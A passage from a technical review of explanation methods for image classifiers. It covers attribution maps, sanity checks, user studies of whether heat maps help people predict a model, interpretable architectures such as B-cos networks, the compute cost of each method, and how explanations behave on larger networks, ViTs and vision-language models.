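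ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered data sets and trained five networks on each. ViTs can be tested with less computation. Jain and colleagues found that training with missing patches hardly changed how the ViT behaved, so a tester can drop tokens from the original network and measure the model that the map is supposed to explain.

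## Whether explanations let people predict and debug a model

Even if researchers agreed on how to hide part of an image, so that every map measured exactly what its formula defines, users would still have to draw their own conclusions from the map. For example, a user might conclude that a chest X-ray classifier will ignore the hospital's tag on the next scan. Anyone who can query the classifier can easily check this by running it on that scan with and without the tag.

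### Two models with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of the most popular attribution methods cannot support such conclusions in general. Their theorem has four conditions:

- Completeness: the scores sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over a baseline, the reference inputs that the method uses for comparison.
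- Linearity: if the model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.
- Range: the features vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about.
- Richness: the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and follow a few straight lines elsewhere.

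Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear, and neural networks of ordinary size are rich enough.

The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near the input, for instance whether its output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let Spec be the probability that the user recognises the first behaviour and Sens the probability that the user recognises the second, each for the model on which the user does worst. If the user relies only on the scores, then

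$$\text{Spec}\le 1-\text{Sens}$$

Flipping a coin scores 1/2 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the user will do better than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. A pixel has brightness 0.5, and the baseline is black, with brightness 0. Completeness alone then fixes the attribution, which is the output at 0.5 minus the output at 0. Four invented models have the following outputs, with straight lines in between:

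| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution | Effect of brightening the pixel slightly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | output rises |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | output falls |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| D | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | output rises |

A, B and C have the same attribution but respond differently to a brighter pixel. D behaves exactly like A between 0.4 and 0.6, yet its attribution is zero, so a user who took zero to mean "this pixel doesn't matter" would be wrong. A user who sees an attribution of 0.5 and answers "rises" with probability p is right for A with probability p and for B with probability 1 − p. Averaged over the two models, the user is right half the time, no better than by flipping a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues show how to construct two models with the same attribution for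 any two behaviours and any number of features. They extend the result to groups of features, so scoring regions instead of pixels does not avoid the problem.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for B or D. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even for a very simple family of models, axⁿ − x with a random a, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 can be wrong at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten CNNs on each of three datasets of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, and at identifying the pixels to which the output was most sensitive.

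The experiment is less damaging than the theorem, because few users care what a single pixel does. Single pixels are also a hard test for SHAP, because its version for images hides pixels in groups.

The theorem does not cover methods that lack completeness or linearity, such as plain gradients, LIME, RISE, occlusion and Grad-CAM. It also does not cover minimal sufficient pixel sets or counterfactual images, which are not scores of this kind. Methods outside the theorem can still be unreliable. Gradients and LIME also did no better than chance on the images, although they often did better than SHAP on tabular data. Gradients provably give the right answer for sufficiently small changes, but adding a hospital tag is too large a change for that guarantee to apply.

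### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about that. Suppose the question is whether a feature affects the output at all within a range of width δ. The tester tries n random values in the range and reports an effect if the output ever changes. This never gives a false alarm. If the true effect reaches at least ε somewhere, and the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the probability of finding it is

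$$\text{Sens}=1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

Because the output changes continuously, it must differ over some share of the range, and the fraction is that share. If that share is a tenth, 44 queries have a 99% chance of finding the effect.

The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a 1% change in output with a probability above 90%, given a 5% change in the pixels and L = 1. Nobody could test a whole photograph this way. The guarantee also depends on knowing L, which usually has no useful bound for a large trained network. Auditors are therefore still right to object that queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions.

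This part of the paper favours interventions over scores, since every query sets the input to a chosen value and observes the result. But it doesn't favour every causal explanation, because a minimal sufficient pixel set shows only that certain pixels are enough for the label on a blank background. Testing whether a tag can change a diagnosis requires adding the tag to scans that lack it. RISE also makes thousands of queries, and Bilodeau and colleagues list it among the methods that often work better than SHAP in practice, though no theory yet shows when these methods are reliable.

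### Does the map depend on the model?

An explanation of a trained network should at least differ from an explanation of an untrained one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this requirement into two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency map after each step with the original. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

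Randomizing the network's weights clearly changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, as it should. Guided Backpropagation, which drops negative values as the gradient travels back through the network, gave almost the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no network.

In the Integrated Gradients maps, a bird's outline remained visible after the weights in several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the scores changed, and the signed ranking of the pixels lost its correlation with the original almost at once. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, explain that the outline persists because methods of this type multiply the gradient by the input, which copies the image's structure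 into the map whatever the weights are.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the first test to rank methods. One common measure of the similarity between two maps A and B, called SSIM, contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

where σ_AB is the covariance of the maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If a method ignores the network and returns fresh random noise each time, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is too. The method then gets a nearly perfect result with meaningless maps. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same effect.

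Binder and colleagues also show that a faithful map sometimes has to stay partly the same when some of a network's layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank before and after the upper layers are randomised. In a ResNet, connections that skip layers carry much of the signal past a randomised layer, and even the class scores stay correlated with the original ones. When Binder and colleagues replaced parts of images with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect better than plain gradients or Integrated Gradients did, which reverses their order in the sanity checks.

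The argument about lower layers can't explain why a map stays the same when every layer is random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) attributes this to the choice of task. On images with two parts, only one of which mattered for the task, Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the relevant part for the trained network and both parts for a random one. A photograph with one main object may hide this difference because there is little else to highlight. Failing a sanity check is therefore a reason to test the method on a better-designed task. Passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights in some way.

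### Looking for a flaw that nobody suspects

A harder test is whether an explanation can reveal a flaw that the user doesn't already suspect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a knee X-ray classifier and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. They deliberately created such flaws in classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds by adding a hospital tag or vertical stripes to the training images of one class, or by blurring the background of those images.

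To confirm each flaw, they added the same signal to images that the classifier had assigned to other classes and measured how often the label switched to the affected class. They considered a classifier flawed if the label switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time.

They then compared attribution maps by SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. They treat values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

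| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed model, tagged image; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model, tagged image; ideal map showing only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Flawed model and normal model, same untagged image | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight a tag the model relies on (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, when the model ignores it (second row). A bright spot on the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. All the attribution methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

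Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the third row that users can't detect the flaw from maps of untagged images. That conclusion is less convincing for the first two methods, because 0.37 and 0.35 mean that the flawed and normal models' maps were quite different. Without a comparison between two normal models, nobody can tell how much difference to expect.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, found a related problem. They created an ideal heat map, which always shows the flaw where it can, and one of pure noise. The comparison in the third row gave 0.991 for the ideal map and 0.996 for the noise, so it barely distinguishes the two.

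In the 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median rating for a flawed classifier was 4 without an explanation and 3 with an attribution map, TCAV scores for named concepts, or the most influential training images. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the classifier. When the researchers warned participants about possible spurious signals, only the group with TCAV scores rejected it, with a median of 2, but TCAV requires someone to name the suspicious concept in advance.

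This agrees with the experiment on huskies and wolves, where the maps helped students notice the snow. Snow is easy to see and was present in the test images, and nearly half the students had mentioned it before seeing any maps.

Explanations may contain more information than people can see in them. Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single explanation whether the network that produced it was flawed. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80% of the time with heat maps when the flaw was a small square, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was faint noise. With influential training images, the figures were 89%, 88% and 80%. However, the classifier had learned from explanations of 70 networks with the same flaw, which an engineer facing an unknown flaw would not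 have.

The most dependable test in the 2022 study was the one the researchers used to confirm the flaws. They intervened on the image's content by adding the tag, then checked whether the label changed. The test works only if someone thinks of the tag first. Kang and colleagues' token-dropping method needs only a box around the object, so it could reveal an unsuspected watermark, but not a cue on the object itself.

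### What people learn from explanations

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether heat maps help people predict a classifier's output. They recruited 1,150 people online, of whom about 240 per task passed the screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's labels and, in most groups, heat maps. They then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images without heat maps.

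The first task used a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, the classifier distinguished leaves of two plant families that look alike to non-experts. The third used a ResNet50 that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and it had mislabelled half of the images shown. A method's utility is the accuracy of the group that saw its heat maps divided by that of a group that saw none, combined over the three rounds. A value of 1 means no benefit, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

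| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84.1% of the labels correctly after the third round, compared with 62.9% for those who had seen none. No method helped in the fox task. The control maps highlighted whatever tends to catch the human eye, so the gains in the other two tasks did not come merely from having something extra to look at.

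Colin and colleagues looked for reasons the maps failed on foxes. The deletion score, which many researchers try to improve, did not predict how useful a method was, and the relation was if anything slightly negative. How complicated the maps looked didn't explain the failure either. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, it doesn't show which property of the ears matters. This is plausible, but the study had only three tasks, which may differ in other ways.

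These results fit well with Fel's conclusion that maps reveal simple biases but are of little use in complex cases. However, Fel was a joint first author of the study, so the two sources are not independent.

People can also be too easily convinced by explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of Grad-CAM and three kinds of model designed to be interpretable, with nearly 1,000 participants. The participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation but no class name, and picked the correct one about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations therefore carried some information, but far too little to rely on. Participants still preferred a model with explanations, and said they would switch to one without them only if it were 6.2 to 10.9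 percentage points more accurate.

Both studies measured whether people could predict or check a model's answers for whole images. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, by Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, tested whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. It studied feature visualisations, which are synthetic images adjusted to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. Supporters believe these images isolate what causes the unit to respond. Real photographs might mislead, because a unit that responds to dogs' eyes will also respond to photographs of whole dogs.

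In each trial, participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and chose the copy that would activate the unit more. One square covered the place with the largest effect on the unit's activation, and the other covered the place with the smallest. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Reference images | Online participants | Two of the researchers |
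| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60% | 62% |
| Synthetic images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs that activate the unit strongly | 67% | 73% |
| Both kinds | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the key patch | 66% | 70% |

Feature visualisations raised accuracy by about seven percentage points, but ordinary photographs raised it just as much. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden gave 63% accuracy without any reference images. The study covered a sample of units in one CNN, and square patches can't isolate small features precisely. Still, the result is a reason for caution about methods that ask people to name a concept from the images or crops that activate it most, because a name can sound right without letting anyone predict what happens when part of the image is hidden.

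User studies provide less evidence about the causal methods that compete with attribution maps. Colin and colleagues describe one study that used synthetic images so that the researchers knew exactly which features biased the classifier. Participants identified those features no better with counterfactual images or concept-based explanations than with no explanation. This counts against the assumption that people will understand an explanation just because it shows a change they can name. None of these user studies tested minimal sufficient pixel sets or activation patching. They all date from 2021 and 2022, so they also do not cover the newer diffusion-based edits.

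### Models designed to be interpretable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argued in 2019 that people should use models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that matched a complicated model in every case could replace the model. Any other explanation is wrong in some cases, and the user may not know which. Rudin also disputed the common belief that interpretable models must be less accurate.

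The argument is strongest against explanations that stand in for the model, such as LIME's linear function. It is weaker against a tested claim about one image, such as "these pixels are enough for the label on a grey background". Such a claim can be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything about the classifier.

B-cos networks apply the idea of interpretable design to vision. As Wróbel and colleagues describe them, they replace a network's ordinary linear layers with transformations that push the weights to align with the input. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, a B-cos unit computes

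$$y=(w\cdot x)\,\lvert\cos(x,w)\rvert^{B-1}$$

An ordinary linear unit would return only the first factor. With B = 2, the unit returns that factor in full when the input points in the same direction as w, and half of it when the input is at an angle of 60 degrees. The network can therefore produce high scores only if its weights resemble the patterns it detects. For any given image, the whole network is equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a single set of weights, which can serve as the explanation.

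Such an explanation is faithful to the calculation for that image. But the weights depend on the image, so editing the image changes them. The map alone does not show what the network would return for the edited version, so finding out requires running the network again.

An interpretable design also doesn't guarantee that people can follow it. Kim and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, which compares parts of an image with prototypes, or small patches from the training images. It has 2,000 prototypes for 200 bird species. Participants' judgments of which patches looked similar often differed from the model's. Kim and colleagues also tested ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree with 511 decision points for the same task. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the researchers asked people to make only the last two decisions.

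*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the study for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale. It also objects that the study hid the numbers these models use and did not follow the models' decision process. This criticism may be fair to the models, but showing all the numbers would have given participants even more to take in.

Fel tried a different change to the model, training networks to rely on the parts of an image that people rely on. The networks adopted more human-like strategies and became more accurate. If this holds more widely, it would make explanations easier to understand without a new architecture, though the networks would still need new training.

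Researchers who explain existing models reply that many classifiers are already in use, and their users often cannot replace or retrain them. Wróbel and colleagues designed DAVE for standard ViTs for this reason, although it also works on B-cos networks. A technique called B-cosification brings the two approaches closer by fine-tuning an existing network into a B-cos network, which takes a fraction of the training needed to build one from scratch. This requires access to the weights, so a hospital that can only query its vendor's classifier must either test it from outside or buy a different one.

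## Whether explanation methods work on large vision models

Black-box explanation methods run a classifier many times, and each run takes more computation as the network grows. The explanations might also get worse as a network gains parameters, and methods developed for CNNs might fail on ViTs.

### What one explanation costs

A simple way to compare how much compute explanation methods use is to count how often each one runs the network to explain one image. The large versions of CLIP and DINOv2 use ViTs that cut an image into patches 14 pixels wide, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches.

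RISE needs thousands of masked copies of the photograph, and Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 or 8,000. Each split in ReX's search produces four rectangles and 14 combinations to run. If the splits are even and ReX follows one rectangle each time, the 50,176 pixels shrink to about 12 after six splits and about 3 after seven, which is below the limit of 10. That makes 7 × 14 = 98 runs for each starting split and 1,960 for the default of 20. The ReX tutorial's ladybird photograph fits this estimate, with 1,106 masked images from ten starting splits.

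Building the pixel set takes further runs, because Chockler and colleagues' published algorithm runs the classifier after every pixel it reveals. The average set covers 3.3% of an ImageNet photograph (about 1,700 pixels) for ResNet50 and 16.9% (about 8,500 pixels) for their ViT, so building a set for the ViT could take four times as many runs as the search. Revealing several pixels at a time would be faster but would give slightly larger sets.

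Activation patching takes 257 runs if it tests the patches one at a time, with one run to store the photograph's activations and 256 for the tests. CAAP needs only two runs. The tests all use the same stored activations and differ only in which ones the class token reads, so Izadi and colleagues can test all the patches together, with one class token for each. That is about as many tokens as an ordinary run handles. Masking pixels doesn't allow this shortcut, because hiding one patch can change the activations of every other patch from the first layer on.

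| Method | Runs for one photograph | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 1, plus a backward pass | white-box |
| CAAP, all patches together | 2 | white-box |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300, each with a backward pass | gradients |
| Patching one patch at a time | 257 | white-box |
| ReX, map only | about 2,000 | queries |
| ReX, map and a set of 3.3% | about 3,600 | queries |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | queries |

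CAAP's figure may be slightly low. By definition, CAAP also updates the tokens around the tested patch in the last third of the layers, but the parallel version that Izadi and colleagues describe updates only the class tokens. Updating the others too would add about 2,100 tokens in those layers, and leaving them out could change the scores. The total would still be far below 257 runs. Izadi and colleagues also found that the blank patches affect the class token in almost the same way for every photograph. Calculating this effect once in advance cuts the arithmetic to about a tenth, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

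Running times are harder to compare than numbers of runs. Chockler and colleagues timed the tools in their comparison on one graphics processor. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, timed 13 methods on eight networks with 9 million to 88 million parameters. These are the times for one map:

| Method | Chockler and colleagues | Nishankar and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
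| Grad-CAM | almost instantaneous | 0.03 s |
| GradientSHAP | about 3 s | 0.03 s |
| Integrated Gradients | about 3 s | 0.5 s |
| ReX | about 4 s | – |
| LIME | about 4 s | 1.5 s |
| RISE | about 10 s | 0.7 s |
| Occlusion | – | 11 s |

The two sets of times differ by a factor of about 100 for GradientSHAP, and LIME is faster than RISE in one set but slower in the other. Settings such as the number of masks and how many the processor handles at once evidently affect the time as much as the method does. ReX takes 6 seconds to produce a map and a pixel set, which is short for one disputed diagnosis, but explaining all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at that speed would take three and a half days.

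A network that takes ten times as long to run makes each of these methods about ten times slower, so the ratios between them stay roughly the same but the absolute gaps widen. If one run of the network takes a tenth of a second, CAAP needs a fraction of a second and RISE needs 7 to 13 minutes. Masked images do not depend on one another, so several processors can share the work of RISE and much of the work of ReX, which shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. Dropping the tokens of hidden patches reduces the total, because a ViT that receives half the patches does about half the work.

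### Whether larger networks give better maps

Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested whether explanations improve with network size, as they might if larger networks learn features that correspond more closely to real objects. They used 11 networks with 7 million to 303 million parameters. They trained seven of these from scratch, all CNNs of increasing depth from the ResNet and DenseNet families. The other four, two CNNs and two ViTs, were pretrained.

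They used chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. All three collections come with outlines of the animal or the diseased area. Cedro and Chlebus explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and feature permutation, which swaps a patch with the same patch from other images and measures the effect on performance. They then scored each map for localisation in two ways. The first is relevance rank accuracy:

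$$\text{RRA}=\frac{|P_K\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Here G is the set of pixels inside the outline, K is the number of pixels in G, and P_K is the set of the K pixels the map ranks highest. The second measure, dual-polarity precision, is the average of the share of the positive scores that falls inside the outline and the share of the negative scores that falls outside it.

Comparing network sizes within each family, for every explanation method, measure and dataset, gave 90 tests. The difference was not statistically significant in 48 of them. The largest network scored best in 11, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the significant differences were small. Pretraining did not help consistently either. Across 60 tests, it improved the score in 15, worsened it in 15 and made no significant difference in 30.

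This is good evidence against a large, general benefit of size, but any trend would be hard to see in these scores. A map that ranked the pixels at random would have an average relevance rank accuracy equal to the share of the image inside the outline. The table compares this chance level with the range of scores across all 11 networks and five methods. It also gives the networks' classification performance as AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

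| Collection | Chance level | Relevance rank accuracy | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.38 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Pets | 0.30 | 0.29 to 0.46 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.77 to 0.87 |

Many of the maps are barely better than random. The three gradient methods that give both positive and negative scores do even worse on the second measure. Their averages all lie between 0.495 and 0.504, and random scores would average 0.5. These methods account for 27 of the 90 tests, and those 27 could hardly have revealed an effect of model size.

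The larger networks were often no better at classifying the images. On the pneumothorax X-rays, the largest ViT had an AUC of 0.80 and the small ResNet-18 had 0.86. The study therefore cannot show how explanations change when extra size makes a network more capable. Cedro and Chlebus also converted all the images to greyscale and used only two classes per task, which they list as limitations.

The pneumothorax result is still a useful warning, because the networks classified fairly well but the maps almost never highlighted the collapsed area. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the networks may have relied on something else in the X-rays. The outlined areas are also very small, averaging 1.4% of the image, so a map can miss one by a few pixels and get no credit. Covering the outlined area and checking whether the diagnosis changes is an intervention that could distinguish between these two possibilities.

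### Whether larger networks need fewer pixels

Kelly and colleagues compared 15 classifiers and found what looks like a clearer effect of model size. They ran ReX on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks from each of five families, some with over a billion parameters. The table gives the average size of the minimal sufficient pixel set for the 500 photographs with known labels, then separately for those the network labelled correctly and those it labelled wrongly.

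| Network | All 500 photographs | Correct label | Wrong label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge, version 1 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% |
| EVA Giant | 5.4% | 5.2% | 6.5% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 8.1% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| ViT Large | 9.9% | 9.8% | 11.1% |
| ResNet152-D | 13.4% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| ViT Huge, version 1 | 15.6% | 15.4% | 17.0% |
| Inception V4 | 23.0% | 22.4% | 26.1% |

ConvNeXt and EVA, a family of very large ViTs, needed the fewest pixels. Within both families, the biggest networks needed fewer than the smaller ones. But both versions of ViT Huge needed more pixels than ViT Large, so size alone does not determine the result. The families also differ in design, pretraining data and input resolution. ReX stops splitting at the same number of pixels whatever the resolution, so it can find pieces that make up a smaller fraction of a larger image.

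All 15 networks needed larger sets when they were wrong. After allowing for differences between networks, the increase was 2.6 percentage points of the image. Kelly and colleagues suggest using the size of the set to check whether to trust a label, but the difference is probably too small for that in most networks. For ViT Large, the set averages 9.8% of the image when the label is right and 11.1% when it is wrong, and sizes vary a lot from image to image. A large set would be a reason to recheck a label, though a small one would be only weak evidence that the label is correct.

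The meaning of a small set is also uncertain. Kelly and colleagues call large networks "myopic" because they confidently label an image from very little of it, and suggest that the networks may be overfitting, or learning details of the training images that do not generalise. They also offer a more favourable interpretation, that a small set may only mean the network copes well with large masked areas. Inception might use the same evidence as EVA but need more of it to overcome the effect of the mask. Repeating the comparison with several masking values would help to separate these possibilities.

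### Why the two findings are compatible

Cedro and Chlebus measured how well a map matches a human-drawn outline, and Kelly and colleagues measured how little of the image is enough to produce the label. One measure can change without the other improving. Suppose, for example, that an animal fills 30% of a photograph. A small network relies on an area covering 15% of the photograph, and a large one on an area covering 5%. Both areas lie entirely on the animal. Each network gets a perfectly faithful map, which ranks the pixels the network relies on first, then the rest in random order.

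Relevance rank accuracy is calculated from the top 30% of pixels. For the small network, half of these are the pixels it relies on. The other half are random, and about 18% of them fall on the animal, so the score is (15 + 2.6)/30 = 0.59. For the large network, the same calculation gives (5 + 6.6)/30 = 0.39. The large network's explanation scores much lower, although both maps are perfect and neither network relies on pixels outside the animal.

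A network that concentrates on fewer pixels can score lower on localisation, because this measure penalises relying on only part of the object. This may be one reason why Cedro and Chlebus found no improvement in larger networks, though their networks were mostly much smaller than those of Kelly and colleagues. The size of the pixel set is also not enough by itself, because it does not show whether the pixels are on the object, and it gives only the smallest sufficient area, when the network may use much more.

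### From CNNs to ViTs

In Chockler and colleagues' comparison, ViTs appear to need much larger pixel sets than CNNs. Across four image collections, the average ReX set covered 3.0% to 4.3% of the image for ResNet50, 2.9% to 3.6% for ConvNeXt-Large, and 14.0% to 22.1% for the ViT. But Kelly and colleagues tested other networks and found that ViT Large needed fewer pixels than any of the three versions of ResNet152.

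The choice of ViT may explain the difference. Chockler and colleagues used one that divides the image into only 49 patches, each 32 pixels wide, so when only a few pixels are revealed, the patch containing them is still mostly masked. The training also differed. The set sizes do not support any general rule about CNNs and ViTs, because even for ResNets they range from about 3% in one study to about 14% in the other.

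Nishankar and colleagues tested more directly whether results for CNNs hold for other architectures. They applied 13 attribution methods to ResNet-50, a standard ViT and six newer designs, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The table below includes two of the newer designs, Swin and EfficientViT. In Swin, patches exchange information mainly within small windows of the image. EfficientViT replaces the usual attention formula with linear attention, which needs less computation. The table shows how often the highest point of the attribution map fell inside a box around the object. A random point would do so about 61% of the time.

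| Method | ResNet-50 | Standard ViT | Swin | EfficientViT-B2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 98% | 93% | 100% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 97% | 49% | 100% | 56% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92% | 64% | 66% | 90% |
| Occlusion | 95% | 76% | 78% | 88% |
| RISE | 82% | 73% | 68% | 78% |
| LIME | 94% | 87% | 86% | 90% |

For each pair of networks, Nishankar and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two rankings of the explanation methods. The correlation averaged 0.35 and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2.

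Some of the failures have identifiable causes. Linear attention spreads information so evenly over EfficientViT's final feature map that Grad-CAM's peaks often miss the object. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when all patches influence one another, so on the standard ViT, tiny changes to the image could alter the Grad-CAM++ map greatly. On Nishankar and colleagues' measure, the median change was 2 and the largest was 523, while no change on ResNet-50 exceeded 0.5.

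LIME was the most consistent method for localisation, with scores between 80% and 94% on all eight networks, because it relies only on queries and makes no assumptions about a network's layers. Two methods built specifically for attention could be applied only to the standard ViT. But LIME's maps were among the least stable when the image changed slightly.

The low correlation overstates how badly results transfer. On ResNet-50, eight of the 11 methods that work on CNNs scored at least 92%, so their order there is partly due to chance. The box is also an easy test. When Nishankar and colleagues measured the share of the total score inside exact outlines for six of the methods, none averaged more than 60% on any network, and Grad-CAM lost most of its lead. The benchmark includes only one ordinary CNN, so it cannot show whether rankings transfer better between CNNs.

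An explanation method that works well on one large ViT may not work as well on another, even a similar one. In Izadi and colleagues' comparison of four large ViTs, ViT-CX had the best insertion-minus-deletion score of the nine competing methods on DINOv2 but came sixth on DeiT3, while Libra IxG+ came first on DeiT3 and sixth on DINOv2. These networks have similar designs and sizes but were trained differently. A benchmark result for one ViT is therefore weak evidence about another, and a user should test methods on the network that needs explaining.

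The benchmark provides little evidence about faithfulness, the property that matters most. Nishankar and colleagues measured faithfulness by how well a map's scores predict the effect of changing groups of pixels. All the correlations were between −0.07 and 0.09, and the methods did not differ significantly. The finding that rankings change from network to network is based mainly on localisation.

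Applying a CNN method to a ViT also involves choices that are easy to get wrong, such as which layer to use for Grad-CAM. In a standard ViT, only the class token's final state affects the label, so after the last attention step the patch tokens have no influence and their gradients are zero. Nishankar and colleagues therefore applied Grad-CAM just before that step. Cedro and Chlebus applied it just after, which may have made their Grad-CAM maps for ViTs meaningless. Their own checks support this suspicion, because shuffling an image's pixels changed the Grad-CAM maps of every CNN they checked but had almost no effect on those of the ViTs. A badly chosen layer might also be why Grad-CAM needed 63% of the image to restore the label with Chockler and colleagues' ViT, compared with 5% with ResNet50.

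### Models that answer in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, so there is no fixed set of classes and no single score to explain. The closest equivalent is the probability of the whole answer. The model writes one token at a time, and for an answer a₁, …, a_T the probabilities combine as

$$\log P(\text{answer})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p\bigl(a_t\mid \text{image},\ \text{question},\ a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}\bigr)$$

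Each token a vision-language model generates depends on the image, the question and the words already written. Suppose the model is given a photograph of a London bus and asked, "What colour is the London bus?" It may answer "red" because of the paint in the photograph or because it has learned that London buses are red. A heat map over the photograph cannot show which, because part of the explanation may be the word "London" in the question. Asking again with the whole photograph hidden is more informative. If the answer is still "red", the question alone is enough to produce it, and by ReX's definition the explanation is the empty set of pixels. The model may still use the photograph when it is available, which one could test by recolouring the bus blue and asking again.

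*GLIMPSE* (2025) describes an attribution method for such models. It weights the model's attention by gradients, then combines the results across the layers and the words of the answer into one heat map. This avoids running the model on thousands of masked copies of the image, but it requires access to the model's internals. The heat map still shows only importance scores, so the user has to test separately whether the highlighted area is enough to produce the answer. CAAP is not yet an alternative, because Izadi and colleagues leave extending it to multimodal and generative models for future work.

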